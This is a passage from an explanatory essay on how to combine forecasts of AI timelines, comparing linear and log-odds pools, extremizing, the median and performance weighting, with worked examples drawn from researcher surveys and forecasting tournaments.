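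Satopää and colleagues tested their method on 44 superforecasters who answered 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw troops from Mali. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't).

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Giving every event the same chance, equal to the overall frequency | 0.152 |
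| Linear pool | 0.132 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

The gain over the linear pool is real but small. The log-odds pool can't handle answers of 0% or 100%, so they replaced these with 0.1% and 99.9%. They also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because the team's members are well informed and share what they find.

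A weakness of the model that matters for AI timelines is that it attributes every difference between forecasts to information, including facts that everybody has but only some people use. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), which extends the approach from events to quantities, makes the same assumption and also gives all forecasters a common prior. If two people read the same METR report and one concentrates on the trend while the other concentrates on the failures, the model treats them as having different evidence. That may be reasonable, since each has noticed something useful. But if they differ only because one has always been an optimist, the model will include that optimism in the pooled forecast as if it were evidence.

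Someone who knows the prior but not how much the experts' evidence overlaps could compromise by taking the average estimate and multiplying its distance from the prior by some factor. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for the factor with the best worst-case performance, assuming that each additional person's evidence adds less than the last person's. Without some such condition, no rule can guarantee anything, as with the two forecasters who each see one of two coins and have to say whether the coins match. The factor they recommend approaches 1.73 in large groups. In their example, the prior is the past average for economic growth, 3%. If many experts' forecasts averaged 1.3%, the extremized forecast would be about 0.1%.

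The guarantee is weak, though, because the person pooling the forecasts doesn't know whether the experts' evidence is identical or independent. With three experts, a fixed factor can't guarantee more than 75% of the improvement over the prior that someone with everyone's evidence would achieve, and with ten experts the limit is 33%. Neyman and Roughgarden also found that, for someone who doesn't know the prior, no rule can do much better than a plain average.

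### What the rules do to the researcher surveys

AI Impacts uses a linear pool to combine researchers' survey answers. It fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers using the median instead.

| Rule | Milestone | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
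| Linear pool | FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median | HLMI and FAOL, weighted equally | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper puts the 50% year for FAOL at 2116 instead of 2110.) The last row doesn't isolate the effect of using the median, because Adamczewski also merged the two milestones and fitted a more flexible curve to the individual answers. The choice of curve made almost no difference, but merging the milestones changed the result a lot. The raw answers from people who gave probabilities for set numbers of years make a fairer comparison, because both rules apply to the same numbers.

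| Question | Linear pool | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| Chance of FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

If we draw straight lines between the HLMI answers, the linear pool reaches 20% after about 11 years and 50% after about 35. The median of the same answers reaches 20% after about 15 years and 50% after about 40, so it puts both dates about four or five years later.

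Adamczewski found that for every milestone he plotted, the median reaches low probabilities later than the linear pool and high probabilities earlier. In the near term, most people give FAOL almost no chance, but a minority who give it a high chance raise the average. By 2500, most people are nearly certain that it will have arrived, but a minority of doubters lower the average. This is why the linear pool doesn't reach 80% for FAOL until 2843. Neither minority affects the median, so it always gives a narrower distribution.

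Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. He chose it mainly for a convenient property that averages lack: taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

When opinion is split, as it was on whether FAOL will arrive by 2100, a few people changing their answers can move the median a long way. If 51 people say 0% and 49 say 100%, the median is 0%. If two of the 51 switch to 100%, the median becomes 100%, while the linear pool moves only from 49% to 51%.

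The log-odds pool fails on these surveys because it can't handle answers of 0% or 100%. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of those respondents ruled it out. The pool would therefore be 0% whatever the others answered, or undefined if any of them said 100%. More than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. Even where nobody answered 0% or 100%, many of the fitted curves came so close that the computer rounded them to those values. Computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1, so they round very high probabilities to 100% sooner than they round equally extreme low ones to 0%.

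One way around this is to winsorize the answers, which means replacing any answer beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The limit then largely determines the result. Suppose half of a group says 0% and the other half says 50%:

| Lowest probability allowed | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The linear pool of the same answers is 25%, which matches the log-odds pool with a 10% limit. Adamczewski found roughly this match in the real data for both HLMI and FAOL. Using a linear pool is therefore a bit like refusing to believe any forecast below 10% or above 90%. He considers that extreme, particularly since the survey asked people for the years at which the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

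Trimming drops the highest and lowest answers instead of replacing them. Trimming equally from both ends moves a linear pool towards the median, which it reaches when only the middle answer is left. This helps if the extreme answers are careless, but it throws away the best evidence in the survey if the few people who gave those answers knew something the others didn't.

### Matching the rule to the cause

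| Why people disagree | What to do |
|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Add up the changes in log-odds, counting shared evidence only once |
| Rival models | Use a linear pool and keep the whole distribution |
| Noise | Take the median, or average after removing obvious slips |
| Overconfidence | Widen each person's range, then pool |

**Rival models.** If either A's model or B's is right, the chance that HLMI arrives by a given year is the average of their forecasts, each weighted by the probability that its model is right. This is a linear pool. Its wide spread is therefore correct here, although it would be too cautious if A and B held separate evidence.

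The other rules can give very poor results. In the original example, A's 80% range for HLMI is 2029 to 2035 and B's is 2039 to 2049. A sees about a 10% chance that HLMI arrives between 2035 and 2039, and B sees a 9% chance.

| Rule, applied to the chance of arrival by each year | 80% range | Chance of arrival between 2035 and 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2030 to 2047 | 9% |
| Log-odds pool | 2034 to 2039 | 66% |

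The log-odds pool puts two-thirds of the probability in a period that both forecasters consider unlikely. A planner who relied on it would be unprepared if A was right and would have prepared too early if B was right. Epoch AI found that people with early and late predicted AI timelines were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025, so there is little reason so far to drop either kind of model.

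**Noise and overconfidence.** When people have the same evidence but answer carelessly, keeping the whole mixture makes the forecast look more uncertain than it should, because D then measures only carelessness. When people are overconfident, the forecast should be wider. A linear pool widens it only as much as people disagree, so if everyone gives the same narrow range, the pool is just as narrow.

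**Separate evidence and shared errors.** Extremizing multiplies whatever moved the average away from the starting point, including mistakes. In the panel with vague clues, suppose the true score is 40% and everyone misreads the evidence in the same way, which lowers every forecast by a few points:

| Shared mistake | Average forecast | Error | Extremized forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 8 points | 39.6% | 0.4 points |
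| 2 points too low | 30% | 10 points | 30% | 10 points |
| 4 points too low | 28% | 12 points | 20.4% | 19.6 points |

A shared mistake of two points cancels the benefit of extremizing, and a larger one makes extremizing harmful. Recent AI forecasts probably contained such mistakes, since Todd found that nearly every group had expected too little progress.

The Millennium Prize forecasts show how extremizing can make a forecast much worse. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance by the end of 2030, and AI produced a proof in 2026. Extremizing the 20% away from 50% by a factor of 2 lowers it to 6%, while extremizing it away from a prior of 5% by the same factor raises it to 54%. The higher figure would have looked far better in hindsight, but nobody had established that the panelists started from 5% or that they had separate evidence.

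Extremizing is more likely to work on short-run questions when forecasters have different facts. If staff at several AI companies each forecast next quarter's best benchmark score after testing only their own company's models, their evidence would overlap less than that of people answering a conference survey. After a few dozen such questions, an analyst could use the results to work out how far to move the average.

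## Whom to give more weight

The pools so far gave everyone the same weight. If A has usually been closer to the truth than B, A's forecast ought to count for more. Statisticians have known how to calculate the best weights since 1969, but the calculation requires knowing how accurate A and B are, which is very hard to find out for AI timelines.

### The best weights for two forecasters

Suppose neither A nor B tends to be too high or too low. A's errors have a variance of σ₁², B's have a variance of σ₂², and the correlation between them is ρ. If A gets a weight of w and B gets 1 − w:

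**Variance of the combined error = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂**

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

**Best w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)**

In this table, A typically misses a test score by 5 points and B by 10.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on A | Best weight on B | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
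|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 133% | −33% | 4.5 | 7.2 |

The negative weight makes sense because, at a correlation of 0.8, B tends to make A's mistakes on a larger scale. If B's forecast is above A's, both are probably too high and the best forecast is below A's. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights lie between 0% and 100% only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.5 here. The correlation between AI forecasters who read the same charts could easily exceed that limit. But giving an expert negative weight is justified only with very good estimates of σ₁, σ₂ and ρ.

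### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A simple average of forecasts often does better than one weighted by past errors. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces it through several decades of studies. Most explanations start from the fact that the weights are estimates, and luck in a short record can make the wrong person look skilled.

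Claeskens and colleagues' formulas imply that an estimated weight beats equal weighting only if its typical error is smaller than the gap between the best weight and 50%. This assumes that the estimate is right on average and that its errors are unrelated to the forecasts. Suppose A typically misses by 8 points and B by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on A is then 61%, so an estimated weight that is typically off by more than 11 percentage points does worse than equal weighting.

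*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives a formula for how long a track record must be before estimated weights do better than equal weights. Estimating weights for m forecasters from T past questions raises the squared error above the smallest achievable by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T. For A and B, equal weights raise it by only 5%, so estimated weights do better after about 20 independent questions. If equal weights also added 5% for a group of ten forecasters, it would take about 180.

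Elliott and Liao also tried this on a long-running American survey of professional forecasters. They found 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast GDP growth in more than 40 of the same quarters. On new data, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. Every pair of forecasters they examined had positively correlated errors, and in most pairs the two were about equally accurate, so there was little to gain from better weights. When there is a lot to gain, they find it is best to discard some forecasts and average the rest.

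*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports the common advice that anyone estimating weights should use only each person's accuracy and ignore the correlations between people's errors. Wang and colleagues recommend a simple average when track records are short or the process being forecast may have changed, and both conditions hold for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament produced the one large set of scored forecasts from people who also forecast AI's long-run effects. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts therefore helped far more than choosing between groups would have.

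### Cooke's performance weights

The best evidence for unequal weights comes from a method that the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for about ten or more calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert gets two scores:

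- Statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated person would do at least as badly. Someone whose 90% ranges miss on five questions out of ten scores very low, because a calibrated person would miss that often only about once in 600 tries.
- Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower.

The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, which can be zero. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts did badly enough that a standard statistical test would reject the hypothesis that they were calibrated.

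To test the weights fairly, Cooke and colleagues calculated them from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and scored the results on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges, though with slightly lower statistical accuracy.

The gain in central forecasts was smaller. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equally weighted pool of their full distributions. So most of the improvement came from pooling full distributions, and weighting by performance reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. In one study, experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close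 to the correct answer of 200.

Even good evidence that the method works isn't good evidence about any particular expert. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues left out three questions at a time, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those experts had weights that ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which questions were left out.

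These results can be reconciled with the puzzle because GDP forecasters have similar skill at predicting one number, while Cooke's experts differed greatly in how well they judged their own uncertainty. AI experts may differ as much, but nobody has given them a comparable set of calibration questions. Credentials are a poor substitute for such questions. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

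### Why AI records are thin

Hundreds of AI forecasts have come due, but many of their errors have the same cause. If n errors each have a variance of v, and any two have a correlation of r, their average has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is the same variance as an average of this many independent errors:

**Effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

| Correlation between errors | What 38 questions are worth |
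|---|---|
| 0 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

These correlations are illustrative. The tournament had 38 scored questions, but they also covered climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, so forecast errors on them were probably less correlated than errors on 38 AI benchmarks would be. Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between errors. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand benchmarks from the same two years are worth only about 3.3 independent questions, well below the 20 that A and B needed.

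During a single period of fast progress, everyone who leans toward predicting fast progress gets a better score. Suppose AI scores 60%, 50% and 40% on three new tests. Forecaster A, who always expects fast progress, predicted 50% on all three. Forecaster B predicted 50%, 40% and 30%. A has the better score, with an average squared error of 67 against B's 100, although only B knew which tests would be harder. If we subtract each forecaster's average error from their errors, A's score is still 67 and B's falls to zero.

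That adjustment measures how well a forecaster knows the details, but a forecaster's general lean toward optimism or pessimism matters more for timelines, and a single period provides little more than one observation of that lean. Weights based on the forecasts that Todd scored would mostly favor optimists. Optimists might deserve the extra weight, but the same rule would have favored pessimists if progress had stalled in 2025.

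A model that Satopää and three colleagues published in 2021 helps here by dividing forecasting skill into bias, information and noise. For a forecast of a quantity, a simple version is:

**Expected squared error = bias² + variance the forecaster has no information about + variance of the noise**

Three imaginary people can have the same score for different reasons:

| Forecaster | Bias² | Missing information | Noise | Total | What to do |
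|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 points too low | 64 | 20 | 16 | 100 | Add 8 points |
| Knows little | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | Give little weight |
| Erratic | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | Average with others |

The first and third people know much more than the second, but weighting by total error would give all three equal weight. Satopää and his colleagues applied their model to geopolitical tournaments and found that training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all helped partly by reducing noise. A superforecaster's record is therefore some reason to expect steady judgment about AI, but not special knowledge of it.

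Even a long record of short-run accuracy might not identify the best long-run forecasters. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on any long-term risk, so knowing who forecast 2024 best would not have shown which risk estimates to trust. Timelines might be different, but short-run questions mostly test whether people can follow a trend, while forecasts for the 2040s also depend on what happens after it ends. The tournament's individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends. A better test comes in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will score a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

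### Weights without a record

Another way to find out who knows more is to ask people what they think others will say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) recommends choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Princeton Engineering illustrates this with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, so the correct answer, "no", gets more votes than people predicted. According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across subjects including general knowledge and medical diagnosis.

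Palley and Soll adapted the idea to estimates of a quantity. As *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) explains, each person gives a forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts.

For example, in the imaginary panel with vague clues, public evidence points to a test score of 30%, the true score is 40%, and everyone gives their private clue a weight of 20%. Two members happen to get clues of 20% and 60%. Each expects the others' clues to average out to the true score, and their best estimate of that score is their own forecast. So each predicts that the others' average forecast will be 80% of the public estimate plus 20% of their own forecast.

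| | Clue of 20% | Clue of 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | 28.0% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Guess at the others' average | 29.6% | 31.2% | 30.4% |

On average, people's forecasts are 1.6 points higher than they expected other people's to be. This means their private information supports a higher forecast than the public evidence does. The mildest form of Palley and Soll's correction raises the average forecast by another 1.6 points, to 33.6%.

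The signal model justifies a larger correction. If f̄ is the average forecast, ḡ is the average guess and a is the weight people give their clues, then:

**Average private clue = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ)/a**

We can also estimate a from the answers. From one member to the other, the forecast rises by 8 points and the guess by 1.6, so a is 1.6/8, or 20%. The formula gives 32 + 1.6/0.2, or 40%, which is the true score.

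The larger correction is sensitive to small errors. If both people guessed just one point too high about the others, the result would be 35% instead of 40%, while the mild correction would change by only one point. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää) uses people's predictions of others' answers to give them different weights. This method seems better suited to a panel in which only some people have private evidence.

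All these methods can treat a contrarian as an insider. Suppose A forecasts HLMI in 2032 and expects others to say 2044, while B forecasts 2044 and expects others to say 2040. Their own forecasts average 2038 and their guesses about others average 2042, so even the mild correction moves the pooled date four years earlier, to 2034. That would be right if A had seen an unreleased model, but wrong if A just had an unusual view of AI progress and knew it was unusual.

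AI surveys have collected some of the necessary data. In the existential risk tournament, reciprocal scoring had forecasters predict other forecasters' answers. But the people most worried about AI overestimated others' answers, and an error like that would lower the corrected risk estimate. LEAP's question about scenarios for 2030 concerns future votes, not what panelists believe now. The published LEAP and AI Impacts results on dates include people's own forecasts but not their guesses at the average. Adding one question would fill the gap: "What do you think the average answer to this question will be?"

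### How aggregators choose weights

Metaculus has traditionally shown a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Another forecasting project, DAGGRE, provides some support for this. Overcoming Bias' *Wanted* reports that DAGGRE's most useful contributions were more recent and came from people who contributed often, and that a few dozen of its thousands of participants provided most of the value.

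In a 2023 review, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how much they trusted various timeline forecasts, and averaged their answers. Among forecasts based on judgment, Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, got 40% of the weight, Metaculus got 23% and the 2022 AI Impacts survey got 8%. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky got the rest. Epoch AI combined these forecasts with a log-odds pool and got a median of 2045. It combined five formal models with a linear pool, since each starts from different assumptions, and got a median of 2089.

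The weights hardly affected the pooled judgments, which gave a 57% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 and would have given about 54% with equal weights. They mattered more for the models, where equal weights would have lowered the chance from 27% to about 20%. Staff members also disagreed much more about how to weight the models. One gave 83% of the weight to Cotra's model, which estimates the computing power needed for AI from the human brain and from evolution, and another gave it 14%. The first person's weights alone would have put the chance by 2050 at about 41%, and the second's at about 16%. The choice of weights matters most when the forecasts differ widely, which is also when people have the most trouble agreeing on the weights.

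Some of these sources also overlapped. Cotra's personal forecast drew on her own model, and Samotsvety had chosen its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Treating them as separate sources counts some evidence twice.

### Combining three groups' forecasts

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three LEAP groups when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Everyone answered the same question in the same weeks, so differences in definition can't explain the gap.

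Combining these answers requires some illustrative inputs. Counting from 2026, the groups' median waits are 2, 4 and 11 years. Suppose each group's 80% range runs from a little under half its median wait to a little over twice it, and treat each group as one forecaster. To account for separate evidence, suppose 38% of each group's information is private, as in the FrontierMath estimate. All the calculations except the linear pools use logarithms of the waits, so that the public's long wait doesn't dominate.

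| Diagnosis | Treatment | Central year | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Average the three forecasts | 2030 | 2028–2036 |
| Overconfidence | Do the same, with ranges 30% wider | 2030 | 2028–2038 |
| Rival models | Linear pool of all three | 2030 | 2027–2041 |
| Unequal skill | Linear pool of experts and superforecasters only | 2029 | 2027–2033 |
| Separate evidence, if public evidence points to 2034 | Extremize | 2029 | 2028–2031 |
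| Separate evidence, if public evidence points to 2027 | Extremize | 2039 | 2033–2049 |

The central dates in the first five rows differ by only a year, though some ranges are several times as wide as others. Extremizing can change the date by a decade, depending on which date the public evidence alone supports. The starting figure of 1.5 hours would reach eight hours in February 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in September 2027 if it doubled every seven, so 2027 is a reasonable reading of the public evidence. The last row is then based on the assumption that all three groups gave later dates because they had separate private evidence of a slowdown. More likely, they doubted that the trend would continue. By October, Todd thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of 2026, which makes 2039 look far too late.

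A reasonable default for combining timeline forecasts is:

1. **Compare only forecasts of the same milestone made at about the same time.** Otherwise, the weights will partly reflect differences in wording.
2. **Drop groups with clearly worse records and weight the rest equally.** In the tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap ten times as large as any between the other groups.
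3. **Use a linear pool of whole distributions.** It keeps rival models visible and makes some allowance for overconfidence, and pooling distributions did well in Cooke's data.
4. **Don't extremize without evidence of how much information the forecasters share.** Predictions of others' answers could provide some.
5. **Show the disagreement beside the result.** Adamczewski does this for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. His pooled chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of the researchers ranged from 1% to 60%.
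6. **Compare the result with a simple extension of the trend.** The tournament's median forecasts did no better than that.

For eight-hour tasks, the default is a central year of 2029, with an 80% range of 2027 to 2033 (fourth row of the table). The trend points to the start of that range, so anyone who thinks the panel has generally underestimated the pace of AI progress should choose a date earlier than 2029.
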